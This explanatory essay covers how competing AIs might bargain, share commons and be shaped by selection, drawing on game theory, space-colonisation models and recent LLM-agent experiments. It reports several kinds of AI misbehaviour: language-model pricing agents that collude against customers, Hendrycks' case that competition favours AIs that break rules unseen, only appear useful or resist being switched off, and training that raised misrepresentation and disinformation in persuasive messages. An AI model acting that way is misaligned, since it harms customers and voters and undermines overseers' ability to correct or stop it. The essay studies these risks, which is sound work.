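If A visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, B has to swerve, and A gets a payoff of 4. If both throw their wheels out at the same moment, they crash. Suppose A expects B to throw its wheel out soon. Waiting gives A 1, while acting now gives it 4 unless B acts at the same moment, so acting now is better as long as the chance of that is below 21 per cent. Two rational drivers could therefore each accept about a one-in-five risk of a crash to go first.

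A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out that the demands are incompatible.

According to Kokotajlo, which AI counts as first in such a race depends less on when it commits than on how much it has learned about its rival by then. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to any commitment it already knows about, so it has a reason to bind itself before it learns more, and therefore before it has thought properly. The AIs would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early.

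People seldom behave like this, and Kokotajlo's explanation is that they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI might be able to bind itself just by changing its code. He adds that an AI may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect other powerful agents to bully it for showing weakness. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. A superintelligence would presumably see the trap at least as clearly as the people who write about it, but it would still have an incentive to commit first.

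### Ways out of the race

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an AI could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that if both sides race, the proposal could stop a slight overlap in their demands from leading to disaster.

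A power could also refuse excessive demands only some of the time. If B thinks an equal split is fair and A demands 60 per cent, B could accept with a probability of 0.8. A would then get 48 per cent on average, less than if it had asked for half. Two powers with slightly different ideas of fairness would usually still reach a deal, but in this example they would fight one time in five, which is a lot if the war could be ruinous.

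The Center on Long-Term Risk instead wants to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. It studies *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one example, two sides make the same demands as before, but if they can't agree, they simulate a war instead of fighting it and honour the result. In the earlier example, A would win the whole prize with a probability of 0.6, so it could expect 6 instead of 5, and B could expect 4 instead of 3. The loser would still have its army, so this works only if both can bind themselves to accept defeat.

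Another example is a *surrogate goal*. Before any bargaining, a power builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new, such as keeping a useless monument standing, than about what the power really values. An extortionist then has most to gain by threatening the monument. The successor concedes as much as it would have otherwise, but if the extortionist carries out its threat, only the monument is lost.

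These methods don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair, which is an advantage over most bargaining theory. But a power that expects to lose little in a war may demand more, so its rival may refuse to take part. The two sides may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which brings back the original problem. The Center thinks AIs will probably use such methods by default, unless they or their developers accidentally rule them out first. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had killed the humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

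### Do lone optimisers learn to cooperate?

Whether AIs look for such deals may depend on how developers train them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that most training treats the world as if it doesn't react. A model learns from fixed data, and developers measure it with fixed tests. Once it is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it. The patterns it learned to exploit then disappear, and they disappear faster when the model is better at exploiting them.

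In one scenario, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, competing AIs make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand looks high. Hundreds of people can't get a table at partly empty restaurants, even though every system is working as intended.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence would struggle to predict these reactions, because its arrival creates a situation with no precedent in its data, others will react to its predictions, and there are too many actors to model. This argument is persuasive for a whole society, but less so for three or four rival powers that have studied each other closely.

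They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperation on its own. Cooperation requires repeated dealings with partners who can recognise each other, build reputations and punish cheats, but AIs often deal with each other anonymously and their owners can retrain them at any time. As evidence they cite Fish and colleagues (2026), who found that pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, and Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that such agents divided markets between them. Tonini and Galke (2025) did find that competition between groups led language models to cooperate, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with identifiable partners.

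In the pricing results, sellers that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, even though nobody told them to. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society arrives at good outcomes. These agents fail that standard, but they meet the narrower one of whether rivals can reach and keep a deal. A handful of superintelligent powers would also know who they were dealing with and meet repeatedly, and both conditions favour cooperation. Those conditions would last only as long as no power could disable another in a single attack.

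## What happens to resources that nobody owns?

Superintelligent powers that keep the peace and honour every treaty could still waste much of what they share, because each user of a commons gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. The economist H. Scott Gordon worked this out for fisheries in 1954, and the biologist Garrett Hardin made it famous in 1968 as the *tragedy of the commons*. Nearly everything in space is a commons, as fresh water or the atmosphere might be on Earth.

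### Why more users cause more waste

Suppose *n* users fish the same lake. A user who puts in effort *e* earns *e* × (1 − *E*), where *E* is everyone's total effort, so each unit of effort brings in less as the total rises. Together the users earn *E* × (1 − *E*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when total effort is one half.

Two users earn the most together if each puts in 0.25, which gives each of them 0.125. But if one does this, the other can earn 0.141 by putting in 0.375, which leaves the first with 0.094. A user always earns the most by putting in (1 − the others' total effort) / 2. When everyone follows this rule, each of the *n* users puts in 1/(*n* + 1), and their combined return is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the maximum.

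| Users | Total effort (best is 50%) | Share of the best joint return | Patience needed for a lasting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 91% | 33% | 75% |
| 100 | 99% | 4% | 96% |

The last column applies when the same users share the lake period after period. They can agree to follow the best plan, and to return permanently to unrestrained fishing if anyone cheats. No user then gains by cheating if each values income next period at no less than the listed percentage of the same income now. The calculation assumes that everyone notices cheating immediately.

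Overuse of shared resources is therefore a much stronger argument against a world of countless AIs than against a world with two or three great powers. In the model, two powers with no agreement would lose only a ninth of the possible return. But that estimate is too optimistic for resources that can collapse, because the model leaves out permanent damage from overuse.

Partial agreements don't help their members much, and can leave them worse off. With three users, each earns 0.0625. If two of them merge and act as one, their combined income falls from 0.125 to 0.111, while the third user's income rises from 0.0625 to 0.111. Each power would rather leave the restraint to others, so an agreement may need to include nearly everyone before it is worth joining.

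### Commons that work

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that communities often manage shared resources well without either private owners or a central authority. Her cases included Swiss villages with common alpine pastures and Spanish farmers who shared irrigation canals. The arrangements that lasted tended to meet eight conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
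- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users have a say in changing the rules.
- Monitors watch the resource and the users, and answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have cheap, quick ways to settle disputes.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones.

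A handful of superintelligent powers on Earth could meet most of these conditions. They would know who the other users were, and they could probably monitor a river or the atmosphere better than any government can now. But small penalties only work if nobody can escape them by disabling the other users. The communities Ostrom studied also lived inside states that could step in if a dispute turned violent, while rival superintelligent powers would have no authority above them.

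### Can AI agents share a lake?

Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether language models can manage a commons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Other versions use a shared pasture or a polluted river.

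The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, but most models never did. When the researchers stopped the four best models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. When they added a selfish newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the resource survived in only 5 of 15 runs.

Many of these failures seem to come from poor reasoning. Models that had to choose a catch without a group discussion picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount added four months to the average survival time.

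Newer models have similar trouble when they can't talk. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) shared an energy reserve that refills fastest at an intermediate level. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply and couldn't see what the others had taken. All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they drained the reserve below the level at which it refills fastest within five to seven rounds, which reduced their later supply.

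The agents in this experiment did worse than perfectly selfish users could have done. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that such users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. Smarter agents should avoid that mistake, but the users in the fishing model overfish even though they already calculate perfectly. More intelligence would help them only if it also helped them reach and enforce an agreement.

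Several experiments therefore give the agents institutions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) let agents punish one another and copy the strategies of higher earners, and found that cooperation could develop this way with several models. This result fits Ostrom's emphasis on penalties.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim. In each of six rounds, four candidates with different attitudes to the group propose a plan and the other agents vote. Only the winner sees everybody's true catch. The winner reports on it to the group but can't force anyone to follow the plan.

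Across all settings, groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders. Elections may not explain the whole difference, because half the agents in the smaller groups were candidates, and some of these had instructions to put the group first. Those agents often took less than their sustainable share, whoever won. Groups also did very well under a permanent leader who cared about the group. With GPT-4o and honest agents, 90 per cent of groups survived under such a leader, but none survived under a competitive one. Elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader, and that risk is also the usual objection to a singleton that owns the commons.

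*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) went further and let agents pass binding laws. Five agents each need seven units of fish per round. They can write laws as short programs, test them and put them to a vote. Laws that pass run automatically, and they can cap catches, fine offenders, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every setting.

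The table gives the share of runs that survived. The rates aren't comparable across experiments, because Faulkner and colleagues used six rounds rather than 12, and Rehm counted a run as a success only if nobody starved.

| Experiment | Condition | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, GPT-4o | agents can talk | 53% |
| | selfish newcomer joins | 33% |
| Faulkner and colleagues, GPT-4o, 8 honest agents | no leader | 0% |
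| | permanent leader | 53% |
| | elected leader | 63% |
| Faulkner and colleagues, GPT-4.1, 20 honest agents | no leader | 0% |
| | permanent leader | 47% |
| | elected leader | 90% |
| Rehm, plenty of fish | no laws | 52.5% |
| | agents make laws | 75% |
| Rehm, too few fish for five | no laws | 0% |
| | agents make laws | 2.5% |

The gain from lawmaking when fish were plentiful could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When there were too few fish for everyone, laws made almost no difference. The agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live on what the lake produced, but they nearly always voted it down. Their votes also depended on how the ballot presented the law. In a controlled test, an expulsion law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would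 come later and the preview showed no victim.

Two changes each raised the groups' survival rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. One was letting the models reason for longer, but every group that survived this way survived by reducing its membership. The other was giving each group a shared treasury at the start, which let ten of the 11 surviving groups keep all five members. Among superintelligent powers, expelling a member would probably mean a war, so building up a reserve while resources were still plentiful would be much safer.

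The experiments are small, and the 2026 ones mostly used older or cheaper models. Still, they suggest that talking and shared institutions help AI agents as they help people, at least when there is enough for everyone. All of this requires users to hear one another and respond in time, which colonists spread across many light years couldn't do.

### The race to the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked how colonists would behave if nobody could reserve a star before settling it. He calls stars and other concentrations of resources "oases". A colony at an oasis grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that fly to other oases and found new colonies at any they reach first.

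His argument also assumes that colonists have varied values, or values that can change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. It assumes that all colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving. Finally, it assumes that the wave of colonisation has spread for long enough, without running into another wave, for the fastest strategies to take over its front.

A colony at the front has to choose how long to wait before launching and how far its seeds should fly. If *x* is the distance the seeds fly and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, the front advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The fastest strategy maximizes *x*/*T* while each colony still produces at least one new colony on average. Colonies that produced more than one on average could give up some of that growth for more speed and pull ahead.

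Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of them are lost every ten light years. If a colony launches 64 seeds at a target 60 light years away, their number halves six times, leaving one survivor on average. The seed numbers below account for the years a colony spends building a launcher.

| Years before launch | Seeds | Distance | Flight time | Average speed of the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
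| 20 | 4 | 20 light years | 40 years | 33% of light speed |
| 40 | 64 | 60 light years | 120 years | 37.5% |
| 100 | 256 | 80 light years | 160 years | 31% |

Colonies that wait 40 years before launching seeds spread fastest. Those that launch earlier have too few seeds to go far, and those that launch later don't gain enough distance to make up for the delay. On average, 63 of the 64 seeds from each colony are lost on the way. A colony that spent its resources on art or comfort instead of seeds would fall behind, and its descendants would find the best oases ahead already occupied.

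The race also makes toughness very valuable. If a seed could fly twice as far for the same risk, eight of them would do the work of the 64. In Hanson's own example, a million of these tougher seeds are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists at the front would therefore use almost any amount of resources to make their seeds tougher.

Despite the title of his paper, Hanson predicts that colonists would take only the resources that support rapid growth and leave those that would help them too slowly. He compares the leading wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. He wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. His model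 can explain this unused starlight, because projects large enough to capture it might take too long to help colonists racing to expand. He adds that slower waves might follow and use some of what the first wave left.

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's later, less technical version, describes a livelier region behind the front. If colonists at even a few oases stayed, they could eventually resettle the abandoned ones nearby. Developed oases would take too many resources to conquer, so whoever stayed first could keep their territory. Staying would take so few resources that competition at the front would select against it only weakly. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years, so he offers them as a baseline for comparison, not as the most likely future.

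### Would good values lose the race?

A civilisation that wants to create good lives could first expand as fast as its most ruthless rival, claim its share of the reachable universe and only then use those resources for what it values. Its probes would need to carry extra instructions, but these would be tiny compared with the engines, fuel and factories any probe needs. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years, a much smaller effect than that of accidents along the way.

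This reply drops Hanson's assumption that values vary or change. Living things mutate when they reproduce, but a machine can keep several copies of its goals and correct any errors. The reply also gives selection only a limited time to work, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a certain distance can be reached. In a race through endless space, even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

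If this is right, a civilisation with good values and one that only wants to expand might each get about half of the reachable universe. That would be a huge loss compared with getting all of it, but far better than nothing. The civilisation with good values would have to postpone nearly everything it cares about for billions of years, and build that patience into every probe before launch. An alliance of many groups with different values might find this harder than a single government would. The copies would also preserve any errors in the original goals.

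### Is speed worth the waste?

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) questions whether it is rational to use up most available resources for speed. He assumes that advanced civilisations can turn matter into energy freely and send probes on very long journeys. He and Armstrong had argued earlier that a small fraction of one solar system's resources could send probes to every reachable galaxy, where they could copy themselves and settle the stars.

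Hanson's later essay explicitly assumes that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light years in one trip. This matters because the length of each jump affects how many generations of colonists compete for unowned stars. At 60 light years a jump, colonists would need about 1,700 generations to cross the Milky Way, and faster strategies would have an advantage in each generation. If probes can instead jump straight to another galaxy, every star may have an owner within a handful of generations. Whether they can depends on engineering that nobody can test yet, including whether a probe could survive collisions with dust at nearly the speed of light.

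Each increase in energy also adds less speed than the last. In Sandberg's simplest calculation, an expanding power that turns half of its mass into energy can launch the other half at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Turning 90 per cent into energy raises the speed only to 99.5 per cent, and leaves much less mass for probes. Dust and radiation set further limits. He concludes that powering the expansion would take a very small share of the resources it could reach.

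Stopping to collect resources can even be faster than launching immediately. In one of his examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light years away that arrive after 240 years. A poorer group's probes would take 361 years if it launched them immediately. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, its probes can arrive after 214 years. This works only if the group spends between about seven and 40 years collecting resources.

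Sandberg allows two exceptions where launching enormous numbers of probes could be rational. One is a journey so dangerous that almost every probe fails. The other is a race between rivals who have both reached the maximum speed, so that each extra probe is like another lottery ticket. A multipolar world could easily produce such a race. Suppose two equal powers want a galaxy that each values at 100, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of the probes. Each does best to spend 25, so together they spend half the galaxy's value. With ten equal powers, each spends 9, and the total rises to 90 per cent.

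Unequal powers might waste less, but then the weaker ones could end up with nothing. Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can beat the other to every target, at least until both reach the speed limit. A civilisation with good values can therefore hope for a fair share only if it starts out about as strong as its rivals, or if they agree in advance how to divide space.

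Hanson and Sandberg think such rules would have to come early. According to Hanson, while the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later, better ships can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, no one can catch the fastest colonists. Any treaty would have to travel with them, for instance as goals that every probe carries and the other powers inspect before launch.

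Sandberg warns that bad rules, or none, could still lead to great waste even if the expansion took few resources. He cites an argument that resources would be most valuable in the very distant future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. Powers that feared losing their stars to rivals would have a reason to use them early.

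## What does competition select for?

In a race to settle space, the colonists at the front come to resemble the fastest colonists. Similar selection could happen on Earth in any population of agents that people or the agents themselves can copy and edit, even if nobody wanted the result.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and AI agents easily meet them because companies adapt models to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells.

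Suppose two populations of AI agents start out equal, and both earn 10 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent. The other spends a tenth of its income on music, friendship and other things it enjoys for their own sake, so it grows at 9 per cent. After *t* years, its share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^*t*).

If two populations start out equal and one grows at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 11 per cent, the slower one's share of the total falls from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent after 100 years and 1 per cent after 500. If the rates were daily instead of yearly, its share would fall to 1 per cent in 500 days. A population growing at 10 per cent a day doubles in about a week, which is possible for software that can copy itself whenever it can afford the hardware.

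The slower population still grows, becoming about 5,500 times larger in the first 100 years. It shrinks only relative to the faster one, at least until they run out of new resources and the larger population starts to want what the smaller one has.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so in the past. He describes two ways it might not, but says we have no strong reason to believe or deny that evolution would take such a course by default.

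In the first scenario, "mindless outsourcers", some people upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module no longer needs to know arithmetic, and it can also hire modules to write its letters or make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so over time those that outsource outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which no being is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

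Everyone in the second scenario stays conscious but has no fun. Humour, love, sport and art come from dispositions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest way to live might be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Both scenarios depend on claims about efficiency that nobody can check yet. Bostrom concedes that a mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case minds of roughly human size would remain competitive. We also don't know whether consciousness is an unnecessary feature that consumes resources or something that any sufficiently capable mind has.

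Bostrom argues that uploads or AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and that without limits on copying, average income could quickly fall to the cost of staying alive. He considers today's prosperity weak evidence against this, for two reasons. Our desires evolved in other conditions and haven't caught up, so most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, men would be queuing to donate to sperm banks. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let the economy grow faster than the population.

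Play and beauty might survive competition as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail, for example, is a signal others can trust because only a healthy bird can sustain one. But Bostrom points out that much display in nature is related to sexual reproduction, which software doesn't need. An AI could prove its abilities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect it. Not all showing off is worth preserving either, since it includes gang violence as well as poetry.

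Bostrom calls agents that stay conscious and have such interests *eudaemonic agents*, and says others could outcompete them in two senses. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, as in the growth example. He counts even the second outcome as a disaster, because the other agents would use up resources that could have supported good lives. People who mainly want the good things we have now to survive could reasonably find that outcome tolerable.

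### Taxing the competition

Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not preserve eudaemonic life, even though agents who value it can pay for it. Agents devoted to growth might become powerful enough to rob the others, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might change their values, or have descendants who don't share them. The survival of eudaemonic life may also be a public good. If a million people all want it to survive, each may notice that their own contribution makes almost no difference, and spend the money on something else.

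Free-riding should be a smaller problem in a world with only a few great powers. A power that governs a third of the world's people has good reason to pay for something they all want, even if others benefit for free. The danger of robbery doesn't shrink in the same way, because a great power can rob on a larger scale.

Bostrom proposes changing which agents competition favours by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He thinks this would be less wasteful than a ban because outsourcing would continue where it was most productive. He doesn't want to eliminate all non-eudaemonic agents, because robots that own property but feel nothing could make eudaemonic agents richer by enlarging the economy.

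In the growth example, a yearly tax of half a per cent on the faster population's wealth, paid to the slower one, would let both grow at 9.5 per cent and keep their shares equal. But if a rival power of the same size collects no such tax and all its agents reinvest everything, the taxed power's share of their combined wealth falls to 39 per cent after 100 years and 9 per cent after 500. Selection then acts between powers rather than between agents. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it has no competitors. He adds that powers that foresaw this might give up their eudaemonic policies long before a rival overtook them.

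This argument is weaker if there are only three or four powers. Selection in the strict sense needs many variants and repeated replacement, and here there would be only a few powers, which are never replaced. They would be acting out of fear of being overtaken, and they could respond to that fear in more than one way. They could all adopt the same tax, though Bostrom would call a stable alliance that enforced it a singleton. A power could also accept a smaller share if it was confident it could defend what it had.

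Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody created a singleton and the agents fought. He doesn't think the eudaemonic agents would necessarily lose, because alliances could include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. Advanced minds might also be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, so some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a guaranteed place in the winning coalition. He objects that this would be a wasteful and risky way to reach the peace that a singleton could have provided from the start.

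### Farmers, Moloch and selfish machines

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* extends the argument beyond copied minds. Whenever competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, some will do it, and the others must do the same or fail. In the end, everyone has lost the thing they valued and nobody is ahead. Competitors only have to imitate each other for this to happen, so it doesn't require reproduction. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits, coordination and the need to please customers have restrained the process so far. Machines that don't need sleep would remove one of the physical limits. His solution, which is close to Bostrom's, is a superintelligence with human values that is strong enough to end the competition.

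Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming plausibly spread this way. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, but no Stone Age tribe could have stopped farming from spreading.

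The example also shows why Assadi's definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad. Farming eventually made cities and medicine possible. Ten thousand years later, many people would say it turned out well, although that didn't help the generations in between.

Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition decides the outcome: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a defensive advantage so strong that a community could ignore its competitors. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, should think an evolutionary future at least 12.5 per cent likely. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 0.8 per cent. Coordination and defensive advantage are both compatible with a multipolar world, so Assadi's view is more hopeful about such a world than Bostrom's.

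Assadi also suggests that selection has seemed weak lately because technology changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to win before conditions change. If progress eventually slows, selection could become stronger.

Hendrycks applies the argument to the nearer term, where the pressure comes from ordinary business competition. A company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" gives it more options than a competitor that tells its AI never to break the law. The first AI may seldom use the extra options, but they will sometimes help it do better than the second, so more companies will copy it. Other traits could spread the same way. An AI that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, and an AI that is hard to switch off lasts longer.

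He argues against the hope that evolution would make AIs kind, as it has made some animals. Vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, but they expect to need the favour returned. Animals that sacrifice themselves usually do it for relatives. AIs would have more reason to cooperate with other AIs than with humans, who would have little to offer them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" so broadly that it covers an AI that spreads at someone else's expense without intending to, such as one that takes over a worker's job. That usage could also cover ordinary labor-saving machines such as washing machines. His argument gives good reason to expect AIs that spread well, but much weaker reason to expect AIs that scheme against people. Whether they scheme depends on what makes an AI spread, which may simply be that customers like it.

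### The case for competition

Competition also gets rid of things that don't work. Hendrycks himself describes how Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow, unstable and insecure, even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove. Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome. No central authority had to decide which browser was best. A singleton with a bad browser, or a bad theory of medicine, might keep it much longer.

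If people choose which AIs to copy, selection among AIs may work more like dog breeding than natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argued this in "Domesticated, not feral", a 2026 reply in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Breeding made dogs friendlier than wolves, and customers' choices could make AI friendlier too.

But breeders only get the traits they select for. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. It rescued more children and got more steaks, until people realised that it was pushing the children in. Users can see that a browser is slow, but they can't easily see that an AI has given them bad financial advice, especially if it knows much more than they do. Competition should therefore improve the qualities that buyers can check, but it may make others worse. Humans would also stop domesticating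 AIs if AIs came to choose which AIs to copy.

Hanson defends even a fiercely competitive future. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes an economy run by emulations, the uploaded minds of his 1994 essay. Employers copy a few exceptionally productive people in huge numbers, and competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running a copy. Emulations work most of the time, and the economy might double every month or so. Hanson thinks this future would contain an enormous number of lives, most of them worth living. Emulations need never be hungry or ill, they can spend their free time in luxurious virtual surroundings, and many descend from people who loved their work.

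This is a reasonable answer to Bostrom's second scenario, because a worker who enjoys the job may be more productive than one who hates it. But Assadi lists both more joy in work and more fear of underperforming among the traits competition might produce in digital minds, and nobody knows which would be more profitable. Hanson's picture is less relevant to the mindless outsourcers. He assumes that engineers can copy brains before they understand them well enough to take them apart, and he expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time, while Bostrom is worried about what comes afterwards. Also, the most capable AIs so far are language models, not scanned brains, so we can't assume they have a human capacity for enjoyment.

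### Can values stay out of it?

Another reply is that AIs, like self-copying space probes, could correct any errors in the copies of their goals. Bostrom agrees that this could make accidental mutations extremely rare. Assadi adds that a general AI need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. A society that gave such AIs control over its laws could preserve its values indefinitely.

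Even if an AI copies itself exactly, its values may change when it learns, gains a new ability or combines its modules with another's. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which an agent first copies itself and lets the copy undo any change that the copy thinks the original would have rejected. This could help a cautious agent, but it does nothing about agents that wanted to maximise their own growth from the beginning, and exact copying would preserve their values too. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would happily upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. To stop such agents from ever arising, a society might have to forbid experiment and self-improvement altogether, which he finds undesirable in itself.

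Patience may be a better defence. An agent that wants to fill the world with music could reinvest everything now and make the music later, just as a civilisation could settle space first and create good lives later. It would grow as fast as an agent that only wants more copies of itself. If twice the resources produce twice the enjoyment, a 10 per cent return makes reinvesting worthwhile for any agent that values a unit of enjoyment next year at more than 91 per cent of a unit this year, because 1.10 × 0.91 is just above 1. Selection would remove impatient agents but leave agents with a wide range of goals.

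The argument works best for goals that can wait. A parent who wants to spend time with a child this year can't put it off for a thousand years, and neither can an agent whose goal is to live well now. The argument also requires competition to end eventually, because otherwise a patient agent would never enjoy what it waited for. Some values also restrict how an agent may compete. An agent that refuses to lie will fall behind one that lies whenever it helps, even if both are equally patient. Researchers can test how often lying gives an advantage.

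### Breeding language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of selection among AIs. The researchers gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced. To create each replacement, a model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

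One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no penalty for mistakes but charged agents for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. A neutral version had no money and replaced two agents at random every round.

| Average of ten runs | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 → 443 |
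| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents were given no rules, feedback or memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could have been scheming. The average agent in the token market lost about 209 units in the first round, and at that rate it would have been bankrupt by the fifth. Prompts that made the model write less lasted longer, and by the end the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". That market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy, but selection for brevity destroyed it, because the model needs to write out its working to get long sums right.

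Defenders and critics of competition can both use these results. Blind selection produced agents that were better at mathematics than any that people had designed when the fines were well chosen, but agents that were wrong nine times in ten when the charges were badly chosen. Accuracy rose in the neutral runs, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewriting alone may explain part of the first market's improvement, but it can't explain the second market's collapse. Every agent had the same underlying model throughout, which shows that exact copying gives little protection if the instructions can vary.

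The markets were artificial, and customers who paid for arithmetic would soon notice that nine in ten answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues worry more about work that nobody checks, because most real users of AI pay for tokens in some way.

### Winning customers and votes

Training can also select for behaviour within a single model. In *Moloch's Bargain* (the title comes from Alexander's essay), El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In the method shown below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The second column gives the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

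| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
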